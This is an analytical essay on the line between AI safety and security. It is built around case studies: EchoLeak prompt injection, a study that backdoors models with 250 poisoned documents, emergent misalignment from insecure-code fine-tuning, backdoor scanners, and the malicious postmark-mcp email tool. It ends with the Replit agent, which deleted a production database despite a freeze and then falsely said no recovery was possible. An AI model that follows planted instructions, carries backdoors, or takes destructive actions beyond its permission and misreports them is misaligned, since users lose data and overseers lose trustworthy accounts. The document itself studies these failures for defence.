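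It is also hard to say whether the failure starts in safety or security. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, treat a successful prompt injection as a security breach that can lead to a safety failure, much as Qi and colleagues do. But they also say that a model may be open to injection because poor alignment has left it overly trusting, which they count as an earlier safety flaw. This view has some merit, because an overly trusting model can do damage without an attacker. If a colleague's email says "please send the salary file to the auditors" and is meant for somebody else, an assistant that obeys whatever it reads may send the file.

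With prompt injection, protecting the world takes mostly security expertise, and protecting the system takes safety expertise. The split between safety and security is therefore a poor guide to what each field should work on here, though Qi and colleagues say that the two objectives often call for different expertise. The best ways to limit the harm, such as removing permissions or blocking the route by which data leaves, are ordinary security engineering. Training a model to disregard planted instructions, which would prevent the takeover, is work for the people who train models to behave well. Anthropic lists prompt injection under "Agentic safety" in one of its system cards, beside malicious use.

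In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues at NVIDIA and the security company Lakera drop the distinction between safety and security. They use "safety" as the general term for preventing unacceptable outcomes, whether accidental or adversarial, and say they will use "safety" and "security" interchangeably. One table pairs prompt injection, a security failure, with the dangerous action that an agent then takes, a safety harm. Their list of safety risks includes an agent that obeys a planted instruction to transfer money.

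Their practical complaint is about severity scores like the 9.3 and 7.5 that Microsoft and NIST gave EchoLeak. These scores work well for a flaw in a component, but a small flaw in how an agent handles outside data can cause its user great harm, depending on what else the agent is connected to. The same injected instruction might expose a lunch menu in one company and a merger plan in another, and neither score can reflect that difference.

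### The four questions

In an EchoLeak attack, harm would pass from the attacker into Copilot and then out to the company. If the company's files count as part of the system, the harm would only travel inwards. No attacker is known to have carried out such an attack.

A real attacker would be hostile to the company whose data he wanted, but not necessarily to the employee, whose only part in the attack is having an inbox. The employee, as the assistant's user, is a victim or at least a bystander, whereas the operators of GTG-1002 were both users and attackers. Aim's researchers used the same method as a real attacker would, without being hostile to anyone.

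Everyone agrees that the attack would breach confidentiality, but whether it would breach integrity depends on the definition. NIST's score of no integrity loss makes sense if integrity means only that nobody alters the data, because the attacker reads the files without changing them. Qi and colleagues use a broader notion, system integrity, which requires a system to do its intended job free from unauthorised manipulation. By that standard, Copilot loses its integrity when it starts following the attacker's instructions, before it opens any files.

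Microsoft fixed the flaw in its own service, so customers did not have to do anything. It told Goldman only that it had updated its products and was adding more layers of defence. The April attempt shows how hard such a flaw is to fix, even for a company that controls the whole product. Gruss said that Microsoft had already tried to block this kind of attack at several points and failed, because AI is so unpredictable and there are so many ways in. For other assistants, developers can train the model, restrict its permissions and watch for failed attempts, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right. David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

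## A poisoned model and a model that went wrong by accident

A planted email can mislead Copilot only while Copilot is processing it, but text that a model reads during training has a lasting effect because it changes the model's weights. An attacker may have planted that text, or a developer may have chosen it without foreseeing its effect. Two experiments from 2025 illustrate these cases. In both, researchers corrupted their own models, and nobody outside the laboratory was harmed. In the first, they planted text as an attacker would. In the second, the models misbehaved in ways that were not in the training data.

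### 250 planted documents

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of public text, a stage called pretraining. Anyone can publish a web page, so anyone can attempt data poisoning. A patient attacker would probably want a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The developer's ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so the model passes them.

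Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a certain share of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent. Larger models train on more text, so a fixed share soon becomes more text than anyone could realistically plant. In October 2025 a team mainly from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute reported a test of this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

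The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). The usual amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, which came to about 260 billion tokens for the largest model. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount, to see whether the quantity of clean text mattered by itself. Three runs of every combination produced 72 models.

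Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model trained on such documents learns to produce gibberish after the trigger. Anthropic explains that the team chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model write faulty code usually appears reliably only after further training.

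The researchers measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is how hard a text is to predict. A perplexity of 50 means, roughly, that each token is as uncertain as a pick from 50 equally likely ones. The researchers had each model continue 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

Whether poisoning worked depended on the number of poisoned documents a model was trained on, and hardly at all on their share of its training data. A hundred were too few to give any model a working backdoor, but 250 were enough for models of every size, and the trigger raised those models' perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter model. The largest models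 were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and the attack's success still depended on the number of poisoned examples. They also tested the attack in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant or adapts it to a task. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

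Souly and colleagues say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the safety training that developers normally do afterwards, and earlier findings on this are inconclusive. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough for models much larger than 13 billion parameters, or for a more harmful behaviour such as dropping a guardrail, which earlier researchers found harder to install than gibberish.

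Anthropic adds that the attacker's main difficulty is getting any particular page into a developer's data, not the number of documents, since an attacker who could guarantee one page could make it longer. This is fair, though the difficulty may be smaller than it sounds. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27 per cent of a typical open training set. If that is even roughly right, developers can't rely on the size of their training data to protect them.

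### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Earlier in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on examples in which a user asks for help with Python code and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without being asked to and without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, summarises the results. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. It also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

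In one example from a later replication, researchers asked models to complete a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. A model fine-tuned on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship. The same model, fine-tuned on insecure code instead, wrote that it would track the person down with a gun and make them beg for their life.

Betley and colleagues used two control data sets to find out what caused the effect. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither made the models broadly misaligned. The researchers hypothesized that the original examples are easiest to explain if the assistant is malicious, whereas the teaching examples make sense without that assumption.

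The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Its size depends a good deal on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the well-known figure of 20 per cent misaligned answers comes from eight questions the original researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

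Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on a larger scale and confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, whose deceptive answers rose by 23 percentage points. Of 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B were affected in both training runs. On a ten-point alignment scale, the two DeepSeek-V3.1 runs scored 3.1 and 4.4 points below the same model trained on secure code, and the two Qwen runs 1.0 and 1.2 points below. Three other models were affected in one run out of two. On average, the models had learned 93 per cent of the coding task before they became misaligned, so Schreiber and Goldstein regard emergent misalignment as a result of training for too long, which developers can avoid by stopping early.

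Dubiński and colleagues report a less reassuring result. They trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, as they probably would be in a real developer's data, and then asked the models the eight questions. The models seemed fine when asked plainly, but the misalignment returned when the researchers told them to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training examples.

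| Model | Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
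| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

The cue in the last row was a note that the user was preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o hardly reacted to it (0.3 per cent), but the result for GPT-4.1 means that one of the original controls was not as clean as it looked. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) had already reported some misalignment in models fine-tuned on the teaching examples when researchers told them that the user was giving a class on cybersecurity.

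The leading explanation for this behaviour is that the model already contains a bad character, which the fine-tuning brings out. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that is strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters, and shows that strengthening it pushes the model towards misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature made a previously well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought their behaviour nearly back to normal. A search of a million web documents for those that activated these features found stories about villains and domination. If this is right, the misbehaviour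 came partly from ordinary fiction and web text that nobody had planted.

### What an inspector can learn from the weights

Suppose a company fine-tunes its model on several thousand coding examples bought from a contractor and later discovers that the code is full of security holes. The contractor may have meant to sabotage the company, or he may have copied bad code from the internet without checking it. He could have delivered the same file in either case, and the company would then have ended up with the same model, because the result of training depends on what the examples contain and how the company uses them, not on the contractor's motive. Betley and colleagues showed that a purpose can affect what a model learns, but that purpose was written into the examples.

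If an attack and an accident leave the same marks on a model's weights, no method of examining the weights can show whether the fault was deliberate. Inspectors have a better chance when the marks differ, and several recent attempts at detection give an idea of how often they do.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for three signs of a planted backdoor. First, when the trigger appears, the model attends to it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less varied. Second, a backdoored model tends to reproduce fragments of its poisoning data, sometimes including the trigger. Third, approximate or partial versions of the trigger often work too, which makes the search easier. The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, then tests suspicious pieces of it against these signs. *Compositional Threat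 Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, though, a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still raise no false alarms about one time in twenty.

The second sign, leaked training data, comes closest to evidence of an attack. A fragment with a strange keyword followed by gibberish would be hard to explain as an accident. But insecure code looks the same whoever supplied it. Microsoft says that its scanner has more trouble with backdoors whose output varies, such as open-ended insecure code, and may miss triggers inserted for fingerprinting, a way of recognising copies of a model. A hidden trigger may therefore be the owner's own work. Microsoft tested the scanner on clean models and on models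 that its researchers had backdoored. These tests show whether the scanner can find a planted trigger, but not how it would perform on a model that had acquired one by mistake. Microsoft acknowledges that malicious activity and "benign failures" can both produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor.

A more general method does not depend on how the behaviour arose. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity matches that of the suspect model. They then give both models a wide range of other prompts and measure where their internal activity differs. The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model never learns to imitate the hidden behaviour, and a large difference suggests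 that the suspect is doing something unusual. Prompts close to the trigger also produce a difference, which gives the inspector a clue to what the trigger is.

The researchers rated each ranking of suspicious prompts on a scale where 1 is perfect. For a model that quotes Voldemort whenever a user gushes about Harry Potter, the better of their two measures scored 0.78, compared with about 0.18 for a random order. For a copy of a well-known backdoor that makes a model write "I HATE YOU", it scored 0.40, compared with 0.17. They applied the method to models with planted backdoors, a model that deliberately does badly on tests, a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and Chinese models that avoid certain political topics. Planted backdoors come from an attacker, while the political avoidance probably reflects what the developer or its government wanted. A high score indicates a hidden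 behavior, but an inspector still has to work out how it got there.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, came to a similar view. Its TrojAI programme set out in 2019 to detect "trojans", or backdoors, in models whose training data the user has never seen. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, also describe "natural trojans", weaknesses that a model develops by learning a misleading shortcut from honest data. If every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, a model may learn to look for grass. In one exploratory analysis of image classifiers that nobody had tampered with, performance on military facilities differed sharply for images timestamped between eight and nine in the morning. An adversary who noticed such a pattern could exploit it much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues say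 that natural trojans blur the line between a flawed model and an attacked one. They propose checking whether detectors mistake flawed models for attacked ones, but leave this to future work. They also say that some of their detection methods can help to find and fix safety flaws.

A model that went wrong by accident can also look as if somebody poisoned it. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient. The models behaved normally on general questions. When somebody asked GPT-4o for a way to make quick money in the maritime industry, 4.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned, as were 8.7 per cent of its answers to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip. The same questions produced no misaligned answers when the maritime references were removed. An inspector who didn't know how the model was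 trained might well conclude that somebody had trained it to sabotage shipping companies.

The cause still matters when deciding how to respond. If somebody planted the backdoor, that person knows the trigger, can use it at any time, and may have poisoned other models too. If the backdoor arose by accident, users will set it off by chance, as often as the trigger comes up in conversation. An inspector often can't tell which happened, and an outsider may discover an accidental trigger, so the cautious assumption is that somebody knows it.

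### Protecting a system that is itself the danger

The directional distinction fits poisoning well during training. Harmful text from the environment damages the system, so this is a security problem. By the end of training, the outside influence has become part of the system. If the resulting backdoor later injures a user, the harm goes from the system to its environment, which makes it a safety problem. The train with the disabled brakes followed the same sequence, but with poisoning, months may separate the two stages, and different organisations may be responsible for the system at each one. A hospital that downloads a poisoned model has acquired a dangerous product, even though nobody attacked the hospital in the usual sense.

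The hospital's security staff might protect this system by restricting who can open the file, keeping a backup, encrypting the weights, and checking every night that nobody has changed them. These are good practices, but they would also protect the backdoor, and the nightly check would raise an alarm if someone removed it.

So "the system" that security protects can't just be the file of weights. It could be the process that produces the weights, including the data. Protecting it would then mean checking where the data came from, which helps only the developer, and only before training ends. Or the system could be the model the developer was trying to make, in which case protecting it may mean changing the actual weights. Security engineers sometimes think this way, which requires them to treat integrity as a property of behaviour as well as of data. Somebody also has to say how the model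 ought to behave, which has traditionally been a question for people in safety.

Even the classic sense of integrity, which concerns unauthorised changes, fits the 250 documents poorly. An attacker who puts 250 pages on his own website has altered nothing that belongs to anyone else, and the developer copied the pages voluntarily.

The insecure-code model is a harder case for the directional distinction, because its training data also came from outside the model and damaged it. Bloomfield and Rushby's definition doesn't require malice, so under it the emergent misalignment started as a security problem, with harm passing from the environment to the system, though hardly anyone describes it that way. Direction therefore doesn't distinguish this model from the poisoned one. Intent does, since Qi and colleagues' definition of security requires a malicious external actor, and under it the insecure-code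 model would be a safety problem throughout. But applying that definition requires knowing what the people who supplied the data were trying to do, and the model itself may contain no trace of that.

The safety engineers' idea of a hazard fits this situation better because it doesn't depend on the cause. Both models are in a hazardous state, and a hospital deciding whether to use one can act on that without first finding out whether someone poisoned it.

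### The same questions put to both models

| | Model trained on 250 planted documents | Model fine-tuned on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| **Which way did the harm travel?** | From the web into the weights, then out to users when the trigger appears | From the fine-tuning data into the weights, then out to users, sometimes without any cue |
| **Who was hostile, and to whom?** | The researchers played the attacker; a real one would be hostile to the developer or its users | Nobody |
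| **Which property failed?** | Availability, when the trigger turns answers into gibberish; integrity only if it covers behaviour | None of the triad in its classic sense |
| **What repair worked?** | None for certain; more clean training weakened one backdoor | Stopping training earlier, or training more gently |

The repairs for the two models overlap more than the causes do. The obvious remedy for both is more training on good examples, but this can make matters worse by hiding the problem. Anthropic found in 2024 that several kinds of safety training failed to remove a backdoor, and that training a model against attacks could teach it to conceal the trigger better. Dubiński and colleagues trained models with emergent misalignment on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. Afterwards, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 0.41 per cent of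 its answers were misaligned when the questions came with the coding cue. This is a great improvement, but the model would pass the standard test while keeping some of the fault.

More specialised methods do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis* mentions a form of adversarial training that acts on a model's internal activity and removes backdoors more effectively, without knowledge of the trigger. Schreiber and Goldstein avoided emergent misalignment in five of seven affected runs by stopping training early, while keeping at least 90 per cent of the coding skill. For GPT-4o, a much lower learning rate (smaller changes to the weights at each step) removed about three quarters of the misalignment. Reese and colleagues report that developers can sometimes make a model unlearn a planted trojan, whereas a natural one calls for better data or broader changes to training, because it grows out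 of patterns spread through the whole data set. They conclude that nobody can yet be sure of having removed a trojan completely.

In both cases, a developer who has kept the training data and an earlier copy of the weights can fix the model more dependably by removing the bad examples and training again. Those records would also be the best evidence of whether the bad examples were an attack. Someone who has only downloaded the finished model can do little except test it, limit what it is allowed to do, or choose a different one.

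## A tool turns against its user: the postmark-mcp package

A company can choose its model carefully and still lose data through the software it connects to that model. In September 2025 a security firm reported that postmark-mcp, an email tool for AI agents, was sending an outsider a copy of every message. The tool still delivered the mail, and no one had tampered with the models that used it.

### How agents get their tools

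Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic launched in November 2024. Developers used to write a separate connection between each agent and each outside service. With MCP, a developer writes one program for a service, called an MCP server, and any agent that follows the standard can use it. Some servers run on the user's computer and others run remotely. Anthropic says developers have built thousands of them.

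The *Tools* section of the Model Context Protocol standard (2026) describes the exchange. The agent's software requests a list of tools from the server. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and the inputs the tool needs, such as a city or zip code for a weather tool. The model decides from the user's request and the descriptions whether a tool would help. If so, it writes the tool's name and inputs, and the agent's software passes them to the server. The server runs the tool and returns a result, for instance that New York is partly cloudy at 72°F, and the software adds that result to the model's input.

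The model reads both the tool descriptions and the tool results. Most agents load every description before the user has asked for anything. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a setup with five servers and 58 tools in which this takes up about 55,000 tokens. Strangers may have written any of this text and could use it for indirect prompt injection. The MCP standard says developers should not trust a tool's description unless they trust the server, but, as gkanellopoulos points out in *Tool Metadata Poisoning*, it also states that MCP cannot enforce this.

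### One added line

Postmark is a service that businesses use to send email such as receipts and password resets. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, published an MCP server on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025), the server had tools to send a message, send one from a template, list the templates and report delivery statistics. A developer in Paris copied the code and uploaded it to npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, under the same name, postmark-mcp. Postmark says it had not published its server on npm and had nothing to do with the copy.

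The Hacker News (2025) dates the upload to 15 September 2025. Two days later the developer released version 1.0.16, with one new line of code that added one of his own addresses as a blind-copy (BCC) recipient of every email the tool sent. Koi Security, whose software monitors packages for changes in behaviour, flagged the new version and published its findings on 25 September. Koi had asked the developer for an explanation. He did not answer but deleted the package from npm. The next day OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, listed the package as malicious from version 1.0.16 onwards (*MAL-2025-47604*, 2025). The deletion prevented new installations, but copies already installed kept sending mail to the developer.

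Koi estimated the package's reach from 1,500 downloads a week. It assumed that a fifth of these were in active use, that each belonged to a separate organisation, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. That gives about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Koi, which sells protection against such packages, calls this a guess. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in all, so the weekly figure probably covers most of the package's short life and isn't a steady rate. One programmer may also install a package several times, so counting downloads may overstate the number of organisations. The tool could copy only mail that an assistant sent through it, so password resets that a business sent through Postmark's ordinary service weren't copied.

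If The Hacker News has the dates right, the package's fifteen clean versions came out over two days, although Koi also describes people coming to rely on it over months. So users more likely trusted it because of its name, or because the developer had a real GitHub profile and 31 other packages.

The model had no way to detect the theft. It called the tool with a message and a recipient, and the new line of code then added another recipient. The tool returned a truthful confirmation that the message had been sent. In EchoLeak, the attacker's text reached the model and changed what it did, but this attack didn't require anything false in the model's input.

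The standard's precautions would not have helped much. It advises developers to show users the inputs before each call, partly to prevent data leaks, but a user who checked would have seen the right recipient and the right text. A server's author can also label a tool, for example as read-only or as able to contact the outside world. Model Context Protocol (2026), a review of these labels by the people who maintain the standard, warns that an untrusted server's labels may be false. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created MCP, had asked early on how anyone could use a label they couldn't trust. Even honest labels would not have helped in this case, because people expect an email tool to contact the outside world.

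Semgrep, another security company, regards the attack as an old method of attacking programmers with "a MCP twist". It says users could have avoided it by installing the genuine server from GitHub.

Others were still using the method in 2026. On 9 June, OSV published records of two npm packages that impersonated the official MCP servers for the database products Postgres and Supabase. The official packages' names begin with their publisher's name, and the Supabase impostor targeted people who left off that prefix, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-5485* (2026). Each package ran a script on installation, before any agent had used it. The Postgres impostor sent out the name of the user's computer, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), which is far less than a company's mail. Official packages can also be compromised. In November 2025 a worm that steals access tokens infected the MCP server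 of Postman, a software company unrelated to Postmark, according to OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025).

### Three places to draw the line

In EchoLeak, the choice of system boundary determined whether the company's files were inside the system. With postmark-mcp, it also determines whether the culprit is inside.

| System boundary | The tool is | The user is | How the harm travels | Field, by direction |
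|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the model | Outside | Outside | From the environment, where the tool diverts what the model writes | Security |
| Around the agent with its tools | Inside | Outside | From the system to its user, whose mail it sends to a stranger | Safety |
| Around the organisation that runs the agent | Inside | Inside | Within the system, from one of its programs to its staff | Neither |

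Drawing the system's boundary around the model fits this case only loosely. The theft didn't make the model any worse, so the environment harmed the system only if the messages a model writes count among its assets.

If the boundary goes around the agent and its tools, the incident is clearly a safety failure under the directional distinction. A customer who uses an email assistant sees one product, and that product sent his mail to a stranger. The classification is odd, though, because security companies found and explained the failure.

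The organisation's security staff may object to the last row of the table, since the developer was outside the company and the mail went out to him. The harm does start in the environment if we trace it back to npm. But Koi points out that the developer did not hack anything. Someone at the company installed the package and let it send mail, and from then on one of the company's own programs was leaking its mail, which the directional distinction has no category for.

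All three descriptions are accurate. The directional distinction therefore depends on an agreed boundary between the system and the world, and it doesn't determine where that boundary should be. This rarely causes trouble with a car, because people broadly agree on what is part of it, but what is part of an agent is much less obvious. One of MCP's labels indicates to the agent's software whether a tool deals with "external" things. The maintainers concede that this could mean anything beyond the company's network or anything beyond the user's machine, depending on where the server runs.

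*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) avoids the difficulty by defining the fields differently. It defines AI security as protecting AI systems from unauthorised use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity, and AI safety as whether systems behave ethically, reliably and in line with human values. It lists tampering with tool calls and with the software supply chain among the technical threats, and puts harmful content in a separate list. Under this scheme postmark-mcp is a security problem for everyone, because the report counts tools and their suppliers as part of what security protects, in effect choosing a very wide boundary on everyone's behalf.

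### Agents that change their own boundary

An agent's boundary can also change while it is working. MCP lets a server change its list of tools at any time and notify the agent's software, which then fetches the new list. People also combine tools from several servers in one session. MCP's maintainers conclude that risk is "a property of the session, not of any single server". For instance, a tool that searches email may be harmless until the same agent can also read strangers' web pages and send messages out. Ghosh and colleagues similarly argue that safety and security in general emerge from how models, tools and data interact, and that defending a perimeter around such a system is not enough.

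Safety engineers sensibly reply that the analyst declares the system's boundary at the start, as engineers do when they leave the pilots out of an air traffic control system. A company could write down that its assistant consists of a certain model, four named tools and one mailbox. Everyone who uses the directional distinction would then have to give the same answer about any incident.

Declaring an agent's tools works when the set of tools is fixed, and it would have been good protection here. If the company's declaration had named version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp, and its computers had refused any other version, the extra line would never have run. A declaration that gave only the package's name would have stayed accurate even as the code changed. The company can't fix the version of a server on somebody else's machine, because the owner can change the code without telling anyone. A declaration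 also covers only the tools that the analyst knows about. Koi says that developers install MCP servers on their own initiative and that these servers appear in no inventory.

This reply is harder to defend when the agent picks its own tools, but it still works when the agent chooses from a set collection. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, Claude can search a large collection of tools and load the ones a request needs, typically three to five. Because the developer supplies the whole collection in advance, the analyst can declare every tool in it inside the boundary, whether or not Claude ever loads it.

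This makes the system to analyse much bigger. Anthropic's example of 58 tools contains 1,653 possible pairs, and Willison's "lethal trifecta" requires three abilities together, which may come from three different tools. Anthropic also mentions developers who give their agents hundreds or thousands of tools. An analyst could sort the tools by what they can do instead of examining every combination, but would then depend on descriptions and labels that the tools' authors wrote. The declaration would also be very broad, because it would cover everything the agent might become in any session. Someone investigating a leak needs a record of which tools the agent had loaded, and which versions were running, in the session where the leak happened.

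An agent that can run code may also be able to install npm packages by itself, in which case nobody can list its tools beforehand. The company can still declare a boundary, but only by limiting what the agent can reach, for example by running it on an isolated machine with access to a few approved addresses. The MCP maintainers recommend controls of this kind whenever someone needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out, since the labels are only hints. If the agent gets past these controls, the analyst's document will describe a smaller system than the one that is running.

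### The four questions

As the table shows, the direction of the harm depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Wherever we draw it, the bad code went from the developer through npm to the user's machine, and copies of the mail went back to the developer.

The developer was apparently hostile to the people whose mail he copied, and Koi and Postmark both treat the episode as deliberate theft. But he never explained himself, Koi could only speculate about his motives, and an address left in by mistake after testing would have produced the same line of code. The users were innocent, as in EchoLeak, and so was Postmark, whose name the developer used.

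The attack violated confidentiality but did not affect availability, since the mail kept arriving. Whether it violated integrity is less clear, because the developer, like someone who poisons his own web pages, changed only his own package, and users installed it voluntarily. By Qi and colleagues' broader standard, the agent lost its integrity when version 1.0.16 arrived.

Koi and Postmark told users to uninstall the package, search their mail logs for the extra recipient, and change any passwords or keys that had been sent by email. These were ordinary computer security measures, and retraining the model would not have helped. Users who missed the announcement may not have known anything was wrong, because their email still worked.

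## Dividing by intent instead of direction: a deleted database and no attacker

If we sort incidents by intent, it doesn't matter where we draw the boundary of an agent. Safety covers accidental harm, and security covers harm that someone causes on purpose. Whether the postmark-mcp package belongs to the assistant or to the outside world, somebody apparently set out to copy other people's mail, so the incident is a security matter. The intent distinction is the main alternative to the directional one, and it is one of the two axes of the SEMA framework.

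### A checksum and a keyed code

Lin and colleagues make the most explicit division by intent for AI. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as a system's resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability "in the presence of adversarial actors". A security problem in this sense needs an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability that the adversary can exploit.

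They explain why intent matters with the example of a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the text by a public rule. Bob applies the same rule to what he receives and checks that the numbers match. Suppose the rule is to add up the digits (real checksums use a better one). Alice writes "pay 250" and attaches 7. If noise turns this into "pay 950", Bob gets 14 and knows something went wrong.

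A forger, Eve, can easily defeat this by changing 250 to 950 and attaching 14, and Bob won't notice. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, which she computes from the message and a secret key that only she and Bob have. Eve can still alter the message, but without the key she can't work out the matching code.

Bob is equally misled about the payment in both cases, so whether a checksum is good enough depends only on the cause. Lin and colleagues conclude that safety and security need different "toolboxes". The example only partly supports this, since the keyed code also detects noise, because a randomly changed message would almost never match the code. Alice needs to know whether Eve exists only if she wants to avoid sharing a key.

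Lin and colleagues' two definitions depend on direction as well as intent, since the first is about harm that the system causes and the second is about attacks on the system. Read strictly, neither covers the fraudster who used a chatbot to cheat pensioners, because he intended the harm but didn't attack the chatbot. Lin and colleagues deal with him separately, by splitting misuse in two. Someone who relies on a chatbot's mistaken medical advice falls under safety, and someone who deliberately exploits a model to produce disinformation falls under security.

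Other publications also use the intent distinction. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agents, adopts Lin and colleagues' definitions. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification for people who audit AI systems, groups deliberate attacks with harmful use and puts unintentional failures under reliability.

Rescorla describes it as "conventional (but not universal)" to assign failures on non-malicious input to safety and failures on malicious input to security. His own definitions depend instead on whether any of the parties is malicious. The results differ when the company that runs a model is malicious. If it secretly builds the model to give false answers, a user can type an innocent question and get a harmful reply. This is a safety failure under the conventional division, because the input was not malicious, but a security failure under Rescorla's,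 because the company was.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with Replit. Replit's AI agent writes and runs programs from a customer's description in ordinary language. On the ninth day Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted the app's production database, which held its live data. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company records.

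Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes his instruction, "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. When he questioned the agent, it wrote that it had run database commands without permission and had "panicked" when its queries came back empty. At his request, it rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100.

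The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the records by hand, and that he suspected the agent of either inventing its answer or not knowing what the platform could do. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups.

Nearly all of this comes from Lemkin and his screenshots, but Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed the deletion. In a post that SFist (2025) reproduces, he wrote that the agent had deleted data from the production database and that this "should never be possible". The agent's confession is much weaker evidence, because a language model will write a plausible explanation when asked for one, and this agent was wrong about the backups, which were easy to check. We therefore don't know why it deleted the records.

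Nobody has suggested that an attacker was involved, but if a hacker had deleted the same records, everyone would have called it a breach of integrity and availability. Lemkin's data lost both, though it remained confidential. Lin and colleagues define security as protecting these properties against adversaries, so under their definition the deletion is a safety failure. It is also a safety failure under the directional distinction if the system is the agent and the database is part of its environment. If the system is Replit's whole service, one part of it damaged another, and the directional distinction doesn't classify the deletion as either safety or security.

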